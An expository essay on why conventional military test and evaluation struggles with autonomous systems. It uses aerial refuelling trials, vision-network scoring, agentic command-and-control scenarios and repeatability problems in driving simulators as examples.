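# Completeness, repeatability and safety in testing autonomous military systems

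## What conventional military testing assumes

Military test and evaluation determines whether a weapon, vehicle or other piece of equipment does what its buyers asked for, and whether its users can use it for its purpose. Testers run the equipment under chosen conditions, measure what happens and report to the officials who decide on production and use. These methods were developed for machines operated by people. Autonomous systems choose their own actions based on what they perceive, without continuous human control, so the assumptions behind these methods fit them badly.

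### From requirement to verdict

Suppose an army wants a truck that can climb a steep slope with a full load. It writes this down with numbers as a requirement, which test engineers turn into a plan. They define the system under test, which is the hardware, software and people whose behaviour the test should characterise. This could be the truck alone or the truck with its driver. They list the factors that might change the outcome, such as load, surface and air temperature, and choose test points, each of which combines specific values of those factors. The test points are always a small sample of the operating envelope, the full set of conditions in which the truck should perform.

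The trial takes place on a range, which is an area of land, water or airspace that the authorities keep clear of the public and fit with instruments. Engineers record speed, engine temperature and wheel slip, then compare the figures with the requirement to reach a verdict. For a truck climbing a slope, the test oracle (the rule or judge that decides whether the observed behaviour was correct) is obvious, because the truck either reaches the top or doesn't.

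Armed forces run such trials at two stages. Developmental testing takes place during design and development, to find faults and check specifications. In operational testing, typical users try the equipment in realistic conditions to judge whether it works in its mission. *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation* (Ferreira, Medvidović and colleagues, 2010) describes how the US Army divided the work between two commands. One tested systems still in development, and the other gathered data on whether a system was effective, suitable and supportable for a unit's mission. The truck might satisfy the engineers on a measured slope and then fail with an ordinary transport company because drivers in winter gloves cannot work the gear selector at night.

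Good testing depends largely on choosing the right test points. Ferreira and colleagues stress the manufacturer's role in this choice, since the manufacturer knows the design best. Testers who understand how a system's parts fit together and how they fail can choose the points that matter most, instead of treating the system as a black box.

### The step from the range to the field

Nobody buys a truck for the test slope. The verdict concerns roads the truck has not yet driven, and the step from one to the other is an inference with four premises:

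1. The tested thing is the fielded thing. Whatever affects the result in use was inside the boundary of the system under test, and has not changed since (the boundary premise).
2. The same conditions give the same result, apart from a small scatter that the testers can measure (the repeatability premise).
3. The tested points stand for the untested ones in the operating envelope (the coverage premise).
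4. Testers can run the trial without unacceptable harm to people or property (the safety premise).

If all four premises hold, good results on the range are grounds for expecting good results in the field. Let *r*(*s*, *c*) be the result when system *s* operates under conditions *c*. The boundary premise lets the tester substitute the test article for the fielded system *s*. The repeatability premise makes it possible to learn *r*, since a result that varied freely with *s* and *c* held fixed would be little help in predicting the next run. The coverage premise lets the tester infer *r* for untested conditions from its known values.

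The safety premise differs from the others because it determines which values of *r* testers can observe, rather than making a claim about *r* itself. When a range does not allow dangerous test points, testers must rely on the coverage premise to estimate *r* in exactly the conditions where a wrong guess does the most harm.

Flight testers clear a new aircraft through speed and altitude step by step, and inferences from test results are about as strong here as they ever get. A hypothetical jet might be tested for one hazard, flutter, in which the passing air feeds energy into a vibrating wing until the wing breaks. Flutter depends largely on dynamic pressure, *q* = ½ρ*v*², where ρ is air density and *v* is the aircraft's speed through the air. The first flights are slow and high, to keep *q* low. At each test point, the pilot holds speed and altitude while a device shakes the wing and engineers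 on the ground measure how quickly the vibration dies away. They express this as a damping ratio, which falls to zero when the vibration no longer dies out.

Suppose the damping ratio is 6 per cent at 200 metres per second and 5 per cent at 220. At constant altitude, that increase in speed raises the dynamic pressure, *q*, by 21 per cent. A straight line through the two readings, plotted against *q*, predicts a little under 4 per cent at 240. If the measured value is 3.8 per cent, the team goes on to the next speed. If it is 2.5, the team stops and looks for what is missing from the model. Damping can also fall abruptly, especially near the speed of sound, so flight testers use smaller speed steps there.

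This procedure relies on all four premises. The test airframe matches the production airframe in mass and stiffness. Flying the 220 point again next week gives about 5 per cent again, so if the figure changes when a new wing-tip tank is fitted, the engineers can attribute the change to the tank. A few dozen points can represent a continuum of speeds and altitudes because the physics connects them. The trial is tolerably safe because engineers can use each reading to predict the next before anyone flies it. The safety premise therefore depends on the coverage premise, since the same gradual change that lets engineers fill in untested points also gives them warning as they approach dangerous ones. If the response jumped unpredictably between neighbouring points, the team could not predict how the aircraft would behave in the field and would lose that warning during the trial.

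### What the crew used to supply

These assumptions were never strictly true. Prototypes differ from production models, the weather changes from day to day, and an operational trial with a hundred soldiers on each side will not unfold the same way twice. Conventional testing already covered systems that included people, whose behaviour is not repeatable, so a sceptic can fairly ask what autonomy changes.

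Conventional military testing assumes that human operators are already competent. A fighter trial doesn't check whether the pilot will notice a fuel truck parked on the runway, because the test programme relies on selection, years of training and common sense to cover that. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses (2018), a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, failures that human training and common sense once prevented now call for explicit assurance through testing. Ferreira and colleagues observe that traditional programmes, built around crewed systems, explored how a system interacted with its surroundings only at a basic level, by trying the interactions that testers expected. This was reasonable with a competent crew aboard, because the crew dealt with the rest.

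The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats the lack of continuous operator control as a key challenge of the field. It adds that when a machine takes physical actions independently, responsibility and risk shift from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. The sceptic is right that the four premises were always approximations, but they were good enough in large part because of the crew.

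### Automation and autonomy

An uncrewed vehicle is not necessarily autonomous. Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance*, noted that the unmanned vehicles then in service were "tele-operated", meaning that a remote pilot flew them over a radio link. Because a human still makes the decisions for such a vehicle, conventional testing methods mostly still apply.

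Scheidt and colleagues distinguish automatic from autonomous systems, following a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. In the board's terms, an automatic system meets a stimulus with a response its designers chose, while an autonomous system uses a problem-solving method they designed to work out its response at run time. A simple autopilot that holds altitude is automatic, but an aircraft that receives a destination and picks its own way around a storm and a hostile radar is autonomous. Engineers can list in advance what the autopilot should do in each condition and test it against that list. Scheidt and colleagues argue that no such list can exist for the autonomous aircraft, because a table of conditions and responses would be too large to fill in and because the aircraft is designed to work without one.

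The line between automated and autonomous systems is not sharp. Even a simple autopilot computes its control movements from an equation as it runs, and no designer listed them in advance. In practice, the two kinds of system differ in how fully a tester can work out from the specification, without running the system, what it should do next. The Department of Defense's guidebook draws a similarly imprecise line. It excludes "automatic systems without complex rules" and covers systems whose decisions come from machine learning or from complex programming rules, so a machine can count as autonomous without having learned anything from data. A US test-technology briefing to NATO in 2018 described three eras of systems: automated, autonomous and intelligent. The Defense Science Board's line falls between the first two.

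Scheidt and colleagues hold that an autonomous system should be judged by how its action affects the operator's goals and constraints, whatever the particular action was. Going left around a storm and going right may both be correct, so an engineer cannot test the system against a checklist of expected responses.

### How testers first stated the problem

Practitioners expected problems with testing autonomous systems some years before they could describe them systematically. In August 2009, developers and testers from the US services met university researchers at Fort Hood in Texas, and the researchers asked them to name the key challenges in testing unmanned and autonomous systems. Ferreira and colleagues grouped the answers under fourteen headings. The difficulty of reproducing a realistic operational environment, the potential for unintended emergent behaviour, and safety all bear directly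 on whether results from a test range will hold in the field. Other challenges, such as inexperienced testers and too much data, would arise with any new technology, and money or training would solve them. The list is good evidence of what worried practitioners but of little else, because the researchers collected the answers by going round a table and said that further work would have to establish whether the list was complete.

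A 2010 draft roadmap from the Test Resource Management Center, the Pentagon office that oversees test facilities, listed seven gaps in testing autonomous systems. Among other things, testers lacked tools to predict what a system would do, ways to imitate the complexity of a mission "with assured safety", and reference data that recorded both what a system decided and what was actually true.

Among these early statements, the 2015 paper by Scheidt and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory comes closest to treating completeness, repeatability and safety together. The conditions that might trigger autonomous behaviour vary without limit. This variety and the complicated interactions among several autonomous systems make it extremely hard to compare one performance with another. An unpredictable system may also make decisions that the managers of live test ranges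 consider unsafe.

They contrast this with testing a mature platform with an upgraded part, which they write "is not difficult" because engineers know which variables matter and can apply design of experiments, a statistical method for learning much from few trials. Suppose three factors might affect a sensor: range (near or far), light (day or night) and target motion (still or moving). Trying every combination takes eight trials. A standard half-size plan takes four: near, day, moving; near, night, still; far, day, still; and far, night, moving. Each setting appears in two trials, so the engineer can estimate the effect of all three factors with half as many trials.

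Running fewer trials makes some effects impossible to separate. In those four trials, the target moves exactly when range and light are both at their easier setting or both at their harder one. If darkness harms the sensor only at long range, engineers cannot distinguish that joint effect from the effect of motion. They accept this risk when they have reason to think such joint effects are small. Scheidt and colleagues say that the variables behind an autonomous system's decisions are interdependent, and often poorly defined or unknown. Both problems make the smaller set of trials harder to justify, because a planner cannot ignore joint effects that drive the system's behaviour or assign settings to a factor that nobody has identified.

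The case against the assumptions of conventional testing is strongest for a vehicle that its command link can't reach. The vehicle builds a picture of the world from its own sensors, and that picture changes with the weather, the quality of the sensors and the actions of everyone nearby. Because some of those people are reacting to the vehicle, the test itself produces some of what a conventional plan would list as test conditions.

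Two of their claims are stronger than they need to be. They attribute the difficulty of testing an autonomous vehicle to an infinite number of conditions, but speed and altitude also take infinitely many values, and a few dozen test points were enough for the jet. The autonomous vehicle is harder to test because it lacks a trusted rule, like the one that links damping to dynamic pressure, for carrying a result from one point to its neighbours. They also claim that nobody can understand the effect of autonomous actions unless testing covers every possible response by outside decision-makers, such as adversaries. Taken literally, this standard would have ruled out every crewed fighter, since no trial ever covered all of an enemy pilot's options. The claim is more sensibly read as a warning that the operating envelope should include an opponent's choices, which conventional plans covered only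 slightly.

Test safety, the protection of people and property during a test, is distinct from system safety, the absence of unacceptable hazards in the intended use. A decision that a range manager considers unsafe may be right for the mission, as when an aircraft cuts across a corner of closed airspace to escape a threat.

Scheidt and colleagues were also presenting a product, a test infrastructure called TACE, so they had a reason to describe the need as urgent. TACE uses live, virtual and constructive testing, which mixes real equipment (live), people operating simulated vehicles (virtual) and wholly simulated entities (constructive). A real drone can thus fly over an empty range while its software receives sensor data about simulated ships and aircraft. Koopman and Wagner, who had no stake in TACE, reported similar problems with self-driving cars in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle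 Testing and Validation* (2016). They warned that nondeterministic algorithms, which can give different outputs for the same input, make tests unrepeatable. They also pointed out that in a system built by machine learning the requirements are implicit in the training data, so the tester has no written standard.

More lists followed. A 2015 workshop, reported in 2016, identified eight challenge areas in testing autonomous systems, and by 2019 an extended version had ten. The Institute for Defense Analyses made a separate list of ten challenges and matched each to existing or possible new test methods. This analysis became the basis of a training course available to the Pentagon's acquisition staff from September 2019. By 2025 the Department of Defense listed two overarching challenges and thirteen specific ones.

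Most of the premises appear in some form among the thirteen headings. Integration with other systems and teaming with people raise the question of where the system under test ends. Dynamic learning and the evolution of missions raise the question of whether the fielded system is still the one that was tested. Test adequacy and coverage share a heading, and safety has its own. Repeatability has none, which is odd because so much of the rest depends on it. Without some agreement between repeated runs, a tester cannot tell whether a software change improved the system or the second run was lucky. The remaining headings, including personnel, infrastructure and data, mostly concern what is needed to run tests. Such a list is useful to a programme manager, who has to deal with everything on it, but less useful for working out which difficulties more money would solve and which undermine the inference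 however many tests a programme can afford.

Three missions challenge different assumptions of conventional testing. In autonomous aerial refuelling, two aircraft join in flight to pass fuel, with software flying at least one of them, and each aircraft's behaviour becomes part of the other's test. In autonomous port protection, unmanned craft guard a harbour against intruders who watch and adapt, so repeating a trial can produce a different encounter. In autonomous cargo transport, a vehicle finds its own way to people who need supplies and can face more combinations of terrain, weather and obstacles than any test programme could try.

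## The boundary of the system under test, and autonomous aerial refuelling

A system boundary is the line a test team draws between the system under test and the test conditions. In the notation *r*(*s*, *c*), the boundary determines which facts belong to *s* and which to *c*. For the army truck, the team might count the engine, gearbox, tyres and driver as part of the system, and the slope, load and weather as conditions.

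Once the boundary is set, the team knows which inputs to control, such as the angle of the slope, and which outputs to record, such as speed. It can list the interfaces, where something crosses the boundary, such as the contact between tyre and road. It also knows who must repair a fault. If the truck stalls because of dirty fuel, the manufacturer can point to the fuel specification in the contract, and the army has to check its own depot.

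If testers draw the boundary badly, they measure the wrong thing, however accurately. For example, if the team leaves the driver outside the boundary and then uses its best driver for every run, the results apply only to the truck when an expert drives it.

### What moves inside with autonomy

The Department of Defense analyses autonomous systems with the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model of how a person or machine turns information into action. Its 2025 guidebook applies the loop to an uncrewed undersea vehicle. The vehicle observes when its sensors convert sound and other signals into digital data. It orients when software combines those data with stored information to interpret them, for instance by classifying an echo as a rock or a mine. It decides when software selects a course of action, given the mission's priorities and the remaining battery power. It acts when it turns, sends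 a message or drops a marker. Ordinary instruments can measure much of the observing and acting, because both involve the sea itself, but orienting and deciding take place entirely in software.

On a remotely piloted vehicle, a trained operator does most of the orienting and deciding. The department notes that a concept of operations, the document that describes how a force will use a system, traditionally leaves many assumptions unstated because people infer them correctly. When the machine takes over orienting and deciding, somebody has to write those assumptions out, which is hard even for small tasks. In the department's example, engineers want a robot arm to pick up a tool without hitting anything. If they write that the arm must grasp the tool but must not touch objects, the requirements conflict, because the tool is an object. If they list the objects to avoid instead, the list will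 omit anything left in the workspace later. A general instruction to avoid collisions gives the designer too little information to build the arm.

Checking each stage of the loop separately isn't enough, because delay or noise at one stage can grow as it passes through the others. The department warns that an integrated system may fail even if all its components work. Testers also overestimate a system when they feed its components inputs that lack the noise and delay of real hardware.

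The machine acts on an internal description of its surroundings, which may be inaccurate. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) calls this description the world model, a database that the perception, reasoning and selection software reads and updates. If a tester parks a fuel truck on a runway, the database may record a truck, a shadow or nothing, and the decision software relies on that record. So *s* contains a copy of part of *c*, and that copy can be wrong even when the tester has recorded *c* correctly.

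A world model can also be accurate but lack information the system needs. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that brakes using only feedback about grip from its wheels. Its world model may be accurate, yet the vehicle may brake badly on ice because the model contains nothing about temperature or recent weather. Better software cannot supply that information, so the vehicle may need a new sensor or a weather feed, which moves the boundary of the system under test again.

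Teammates, networks and opponents also make the boundary hard to draw, because the system's behaviour depends on theirs. Sparrow and colleagues describe a radar that alerts a human operator to possible threats. If the operator misses a threat, the radar may have failed to detect it, the perception software may have misidentified it, or the reasoning software may have classed it as needing no alert. The system may also have alerted the operator poorly, or the operator may have overlooked a good alert. Careful recording can show which of these happened. It helps less in another of their cases, where the human and the machine each adopt a plan that would have worked, but the plans differ. The team fails although neither member made a mistake, so the boundary can no longer be used to decide who should fix the fault. An opponent who works out what the system responds to can also add inputs that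 no test plan contained.

Widening the boundary takes in more of what matters, but it also makes testing harder. A component on a bench is cheap to test, and one party is usually responsible for a fault found there. Testing a whole mission team gives results about the mission, but the testers control fewer of the conditions, each run costs more and a failure has many possible causes. Test programmes therefore need several boundaries, one inside another. The danger is that someone quotes a result from a narrow boundary as if it came from a wide one.

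### Judging a choice between two good options

Autonomy also changes the test oracle. Suppose an aircraft has to pass a radio mast with at least 100 metres to spare, and either side will do. It passes 150 metres to the left. An oracle based only on position accepts this run whichever of these things happened:

- The software located the mast, compared the two sides and chose the shorter.
- The software never detected the mast, and the planned route happened to run to the left.
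- The software placed the mast 300 metres east of its true position and steered clear of an empty patch of ground.
- The software located the mast correctly and went left although that took the aircraft towards a hostile radar.

The tester has reason to expect success at the next mast only if the aircraft located this one and compared the sides properly. To tell the runs apart, the tester has to ask whether the world model was adequate, whether the software drew the right conclusions from it, and whether the choice served the mission. Sparrow and colleagues separate errors of perception, reasoning and selection in the same way.

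Sparrow and colleagues apply the distinction to a fatal accident in which an Uber test car struck a pedestrian crossing a road at night. Early reports suggested that the car had detected the pedestrian but had not tried to avoid them. The software might have mistaken the pedestrian for a harmless object such as a plastic bag, misjudged the pedestrian's position relative to the road, or predicted that the road would be clear by the time the car arrived. Or it might have recognised the danger but left the response to the human safety driver, because the designers wanted to avoid constant braking for false alarms. Sparrow and colleagues wrote before the official investigation had finished and offered these explanations only as illustrations. Each would require a different repair, even though the car's path would look the same in every case.

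A tester can separate some such cases without looking inside the software. If the tester moves the mast a kilometre and the aircraft flies exactly the same path, the mast probably played no part in the choice. This is easy to do in a simulator. Flight examiners also judge human pilots by their observable behaviour.

The examiner, though, can expect a candidate who avoids a grey mast to avoid a red one, because people perceive the world in broadly similar ways. Testers cannot assume this of a neural network, which is software that learns its behaviour by adjusting many numerical weights to fit examples. Sparrow and colleagues argue that mission results and black-box tests, which use only inputs and outputs, cannot verify that an autonomous system decides dependably, because the system has too many possible states and small changes in input can alter its response sharply. Taken alone, this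 argument would also rule out human pilots, but it is stronger against machines because testers know so little about which changes will affect a machine's response.

### Recording how a decision came about

Flight testers glue strain gauges to a wing to find out how it bends. The Department of Defense recommends a software counterpart called cognitive instrumentation. Sparrow and colleagues write that, for perception, the tester must record both the sensor data that reach the software and the changes those data cause in the world model. The tester then compares the changes with a specification of what the world model should have contained.

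Writing that specification is difficult. A world model seldom resembles a human picture of the scene, so someone has to translate it before comparing it with the facts. The correct output also depends on the mission. An aircraft that needs only clear airspace doesn't need to know whether an obstacle is a mast or a chimney, so a tester who required the right label would fail a sound system. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that the right performance measures for each software module depend on both the mission and the system's internal design. Two companies bidding for the same contract could therefore need different oracles for the same task.

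The recording equipment also adds weight and uses space and power that a small vehicle may not have to spare. Some modules are difficult to record at all. The Department of Defense warns that decision-making elements may be machine-learned controllers or may optimise for undocumented criteria buried in the code. The explanation techniques that Sparrow and colleagues describe need a network's internal structure and numerical weights. If the supplier keeps these secret, the tester sees only inputs and outputs, so a buyer who wants more has to negotiate access before there is anything to test.

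Even with full access, testers may not be able to identify the reasons for a system's choice. Some learned systems have no clear point at which perception ends and reasoning begins. A fault can also lie outside the finished software. Sparrow and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on pictures of cats that included only house cats and tigers. It will probably do badly on cougars, although its design is sound and its code has no bugs. Somebody must then decide whether the training data, and the organisation that collected them, belonged inside the boundary of the system under test.

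### How one aircraft refuels from another

The US Air Force mostly refuels with a flying boom, a rigid tube that an operator in the tanker steers into the receiving aircraft. The US Navy uses a hose that ends in a drogue, a basket that trails freely behind the tanker. The receiving aircraft flies a fixed or extended probe into the basket, and no operator in the tanker guides the final contact.

*Autonomous Airborne Refueling Demonstration, Phase I Flight-Test Results* (Dibley, Allen and Nabaa, 2007) describes a project to automate hose-and-drogue refuelling. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for it, and NASA ran the flights. The tanker was a Boeing 707, and an F/A-18 fighter stood in for an uncrewed receiver. The fighter carried a pilot, who handled take-off and landing and could intervene, and a test engineer in the back seat.

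Equipment in the tanker measured the tanker's position and sent it over a radio link. A computer in the receiver combined this with its own satellite and inertial measurements to calculate the aircraft's relative positions. A camera in the receiver's cockpit tracked the drogue. The computer flew the receiver from about 70 feet (21 metres) behind the drogue to 20 feet behind it, then closed at 1.5 feet per second.

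Engineers programmed a rule for deciding whether the probe had entered the basket properly. Near the basket, the tip had to stay within 0.775 feet (about 9 inches) of the centre line until it reached a set depth. A project pilot had suggested a limit that should give about a 90 per cent chance of success when the probe had little sideways or vertical speed. If the tip moved outside the limit, the computer registered a miss and backed the aircraft straight out.

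As the fighter approaches, the air flowing around its nose pushes the drogue away. In these flights the push became noticeable when the probe was about 8 feet from the drogue, about five seconds before contact. On the first attempt the drogue moved up by as much as 1.8 feet, faster than the fighter's computer could follow, and the probe missed. The drogue had behaved normally and the fighter had closed smoothly. The miss came from their interaction through the air between them, so a test of either aircraft alone would not have produced it.

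Dibley and colleagues list four flights behind the 707 between July and August 2006 with the automatic system ready:

| Date | Outcome | Where the trouble lay |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Crew ended the flight early after a hydraulic leak | Receiver |
| 27 July | Crew made three manual contacts and ended the flight early after a hydraulic failure | Tanker's drogue equipment |
| 17 August | Crew ended the flight early because of radio interference | Data link between the aircraft |
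| 30 August | Six automatic attempts, two captures | Mainly the speed of the drogue-following controller |

Dibley and colleagues describe the problems on the first three dates as not directly related to the refuelling system. That is reasonable if the boundary encloses only the new computer and its software. But for a commander whose aircraft is short of fuel, the system failed to deliver any on three of four flights, each time because of a problem in a different place. The hydraulics were prototypes, so a failure rate calculated from these flights would be a poor guide to the reliability of a mature fleet. The three failures still show how much the test result depends on where the tester sets the boundary.

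The count from the successful day also depends on the boundary. Dibley and colleagues class three of the four failures as misses and one as a "false miss", in which the probe strayed outside the limit, the computer began to reverse, and the drogue centred itself on the probe while the aircraft was still coasting forward. A looser rule would have given three captures out of six. The engineers preferred a strict rule because a computer that wrongly registered a capture would have driven the aircraft forward into a loose drogue. The rule was part of both the system's safety logic and the test oracle, so changing it would have altered both the system's behaviour and its score.

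Once connected, the receiver flew 5.5 to 8.5 feet below the best position. The engineers had assumed the average height of the free drogue would be right. Pilots climb slightly as the tanker reels in the slack, to keep the hose in its natural curve and protect the joint between hose and drogue. The engineers had interviewed the project's pilots when they designed the procedure, but still left this habit out of the software. It is an example of an operator function that has to be included within the boundary of the system under test, but that nobody notices until it is missing.

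A standard F/A-18 does not respond to very small movements of the control stick. NASA removed this dead zone from the receiver's flight software for the tests. Nearly all the computer's pitch commands were small enough to fall within it, so the aircraft would otherwise not have responded to them.

### Later flights

The second phase had much better results. According to Space War's *DARPA Completes Autonomous Airborne Refueling Demonstration* (2007), the team flew ten more times and tried several control techniques, the best of which connected on all 18 attempts. These attempts were made in level flight, in turbulence that moved the drogue by up to five feet peak to peak, which is close to the limit for routine refuelling by human pilots. The system also made contact in turns, which pilots normally avoid, and could join the tanker from two nautical miles behind. According to a NASA photograph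 caption, the pilot and engineer kept their hands off the controls during at least one docking, in May 2007.

Eighteen successes out of 18 is less conclusive than it sounds. If the attempts were independent and equally difficult, a technique with a true success rate of 85 per cent would still succeed 18 times in a row about one time in twenty. The figure also belongs to the best of several techniques, and choosing the best after the event tends to overstate its success rate. Even so, the improvement over two out of six is large, and Space War plausibly attributes it to better video processing and software that could anticipate much of the drogue's motion.

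The same software raises a problem for the oracle. Instructors teach pilots not to chase a moving drogue, because a last-second correction can tear off the basket or break the probe. In one attempt the computer followed the drogue through a complete three-foot swing in the two seconds before contact and stayed within four inches of its centre line. An examiner using the human standard would have marked this down. The test pilot, Dick Ewers, called the final version "better than a skilled pilot". A standard written for human reactions can therefore reject a sound technique, but anyone who relaxes it needs evidence that the machine avoids the damage the standard was meant to prevent.

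A pilot was aboard throughout these flights. In April 2015 the Navy's X-47B, a Northrop Grumman demonstrator, became the first uncrewed aircraft to refuel in flight, according to the Naval Air Systems Command's release *Fueled in flight*. It took on more than 4,000 pounds of fuel from a 707 tanker. Aviation Week reports that the X-47B found the tanker by satellite navigation, switched to a camera to follow the drogue and stayed connected for more than 11 minutes. AIN's *X-47B Accomplishes First Unmanned Aerial Refueling Mission* (2015) reports that it also exchanged messages with an interface unit aboard the tanker.

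Aviation Week reports five contacts with the drogue. These show that the manoeuvre is possible, but calculating a success rate also requires counting the failed and abandoned attempts. A USNI News report, reposted by the blogger spendergast (2015), mentions at least one refuelling that the team called off because of turbulence. That attempt was a failure if the mission was to deliver fuel that day, but it is left out of the count if the turbulence was outside the agreed operating envelope.

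### Testing the vision system by itself

Proposals for evaluating automated refuelling often start with the camera software. *An Introduction to Framework Adaptations for Additional Assurance* (Lyon, 2022) limits the system under test to a single neural network that must find the drogue, its central coupling and the tip of the probe. In the paper's notional scenario, an MQ-25 Stingray, an uncrewed Navy aircraft, takes fuel from a crewed F/A-18. Lyon assumes that the aircraft already has full flight clearance and a proven safety monitor with a backup, and leaves the camera's vibration and the aircraft's handling to other tests.

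The network would go through mathematical analysis, simulation and laboratory trials with the real camera. It would then run on a substitute aircraft, perhaps in the background during ordinary crewed refuelling, before the final flights. To decide which conditions to try, Lyon adapts the operational design domain, a scheme from US road-safety work that lists the conditions in which an automated vehicle should operate. Parry, Costello and colleagues combine a similar list with dendritic analysis, which breaks a broad question about the mission into smaller ones until each corresponds to something a tester can measure. They demonstrate the approach with a trained vision model and data from the US Naval Academy.

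Lyon's main score is intersection over union. The software draws a box around the drogue in each image, a person draws the correct box, and the score is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Lyon says the pass mark should be based on what docking requires, and sets it at 0.95 for the exercise. The tester then uses the boxes that pass and fail to calculate precision, the share of reported objects that are real, and recall, the share of real objects that the software finds.

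That pass mark is much stricter than docking seems to need. For two equal boxes of width *w*, one shifted sideways by *d*, the score is (*w* − *d*)/(*w* + *d*). The Navy drogue in Lyon's example is 27 inches across, so a shift of about 0.7 inches lowers the score to 0.95. NASA's rule allowed the probe to be about 9 inches off centre. A network whose boxes were always an inch out would fail every time on Lyon's measure but could still guide an aircraft into the drogue. Even a perfect network could have missed on the first attempt with NASA's 2006 controller, because the controller was too slow. The network's scores help testers find its faults, but to estimate the chance of refuelling from them, testers need flights or faithful simulations of the network and controller together.

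The scores also depend on labelled images, and nobody can label images during a flight, so Lyon expects engineers to make qualitative judgements in the air and calculate the scores afterwards from video. For the complete aircraft, Lyon suggests borrowing from pilot training, in which students new to refuelling complete six contacts by day and six by night. The Navy accepts the risk that a newly qualified pilot may still fail on the first day of deployment. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a blind spot in the network could ground the whole fleet instead of affecting one aircraft, as a pilot's would. Sparrow and colleagues point out that autonomous machines in general are likely to share the same faults if they have the same design and training.

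### Can engineers simply specify the interfaces?

A conventional test engineer could answer that refuelling has always involved two aircraft and that the solution is well known: engineers write down what each aircraft must provide at the interface, then test each one against that document. Lyon's account of existing practice partly supports this. Testers first qualify each aircraft against its own specification, then certify the two together across the conditions in which they will refuel. In that second step, the boundary of the system under test already includes both aircraft.

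A specification of the messages between the aircraft can be close to complete, because the designers choose the messages. The effects of the air are harder to specify. NASA had flown an earlier project to collect data on how hoses and drogues move (NASA Tech Briefs, 2007), and the refuelling team also recorded video behind the 707 before its first automatic attempt. Based on that video, the engineers expected the fighter's nose to push the drogue 2 feet up and 4 feet to the right. In three attempts that Dibley and colleagues describe in detail, it moved at most 1.7 to 2 feet up and only 0.25 to 1.2 feet to the right. Engineers can put a range like that into a specification, and the 2007 results suggest that a controller can handle a wide one. But they get the range by flying the two aircraft together, so the specification cannot replace a test of the pair.

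The engineer's solution also requires a complete list of interfaces before the system enters service. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, call this the assumption of a "fixed integration surface", one of eight assumptions they draw from a review of documented testing practice. Testers assume that they can list in advance the platforms, services and tools with which a system will exchange data or effects, and that the list will stay representative of what the system connects to in use.

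Refuelling largely satisfies the assumption. Before take-off, the planners know the tanker, the hose, the message format and the receiver, and the hard part is measuring how they interact. Richard and colleagues consider AI agents, software that pursues a goal over many steps and selects its own tools and information. In one of their scenarios, an agent maintaining a picture of shipping decides which sensors to query wherever it finds a gap. When the tester changes a condition, the agent may consult different sources, so the tester can no longer tell whether the condition or the new information changed the result. In another scenario, a country connects its own system to a coalition network and brings its own rules of engagement and chain of authorisation. This immediately makes the list of interfaces out of date, along with the agreement about which country is responsible for which decision.

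These scenarios are hypothetical. Richard and colleagues inferred the problem from published testing methods and the properties of agents, without running experiments, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already handle some of it. Their inference is still hard to dispute for any system that can acquire a connection nobody listed. One remedy is to block or record every new connection, so that the certificate for a configuration still describes the system in use. A commander who wants an agent to draw on whatever a new coalition partner brings would then have to wait for testers to assess the connection or use it untested.

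## Repeating a test, and autonomous port protection

Repeatability is agreement between results when testers repeat a test under the same conditions, but they can't hold every condition fixed. A test plan specifies some conditions, *c*, and omits those the team neither controls nor records, such as a gust of wind, the millisecond at which a camera image arrives, or how tired the driver of the target boat is. If *u* stands for all the omitted conditions, the result of a run is *r*(*s*, *c*, *u*). The test is repeatable if *r* varies little between runs when *s* and *c* stay the same but *u* changes.

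A test is reproducible if its results agree when another team runs it, or when the same team runs it at another site or on other equipment. A program or machine is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output.

A system that includes a deterministic program can still give different results from run to run. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's planning module, which chooses the car's path, gives identical outputs for identical inputs. The complete system still crashed in some runs of a simulated scenario and not in others, because the planner did not process the same messages at the same moments in each run.

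A result can also be repeatable without being reproducible. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a lane-keeping model that fails on a road in two driving simulators and passes on the same road in a third. Each simulator might still give the same result every time the test is repeated.

### What repeats are for

Testers repeat a run to measure the scatter, to compare two versions of a system, or to check that a repair has worked. A single run is especially misleading for checking repairs. In one of the Apollo scenarios, the car usually stopped well behind a vehicle waiting at a traffic light, but in 4 of 20 simulations it cut in and hit that vehicle. Suppose an engineer changes the planner, runs the scenario once and sees no crash. If the old planner's true crash rate was 20 per cent, it would have passed that check four times out of five.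 The engineer would need 14 clean runs in a row to bring the chance of the old planner producing the same result below 5 per cent (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044).

Comparing two versions of the software takes even more runs. If the old version succeeds in 48 of 60 runs and the new one in 52 of 60, the gap is about one standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. That result alone isn't enough to justify approving the upgrade.

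*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) addresses the same problem in shortening tests. Delta debugging removes parts of a failing test one after another to find the smallest test that still fails. The standard method runs each shortened test once. If the failure disappears, the removed part may have caused it, or the failure may not have happened on that run. Valle and colleagues instead ran each shortened test repeatedly and compared the results statistically, using a lift-dispatching system and a small wheeled robot. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. Valle and colleagues attribute this to removing parts of the run that added incidental variation. So a team that cannot get a failure to recur may do better to shorten the scenario than to keep running the long one.

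### Why the second run differs

On open water, the test team cannot reset the conditions. In a harbour with two high tides a day, high water comes about 50 minutes later each day. A team that tested at high water at noon can match either the tide or the time of day the next day, but not both. High water falls at noon again after about two weeks, but by then the wind and boat traffic have changed.

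Indoors, a team can feed a robot's software the same sensor data twice and still get different behaviour, because its programs run at the same time and exchange messages. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), software that many robots use to pass such messages. A detector looks for objects in camera images, and every 20 milliseconds a planner computes a command from the detector's latest results. With the same code and images, the planner's command at 40 milliseconds uses image 3 in one run and image 2 in another, because the detector's processing time differs between the runs.

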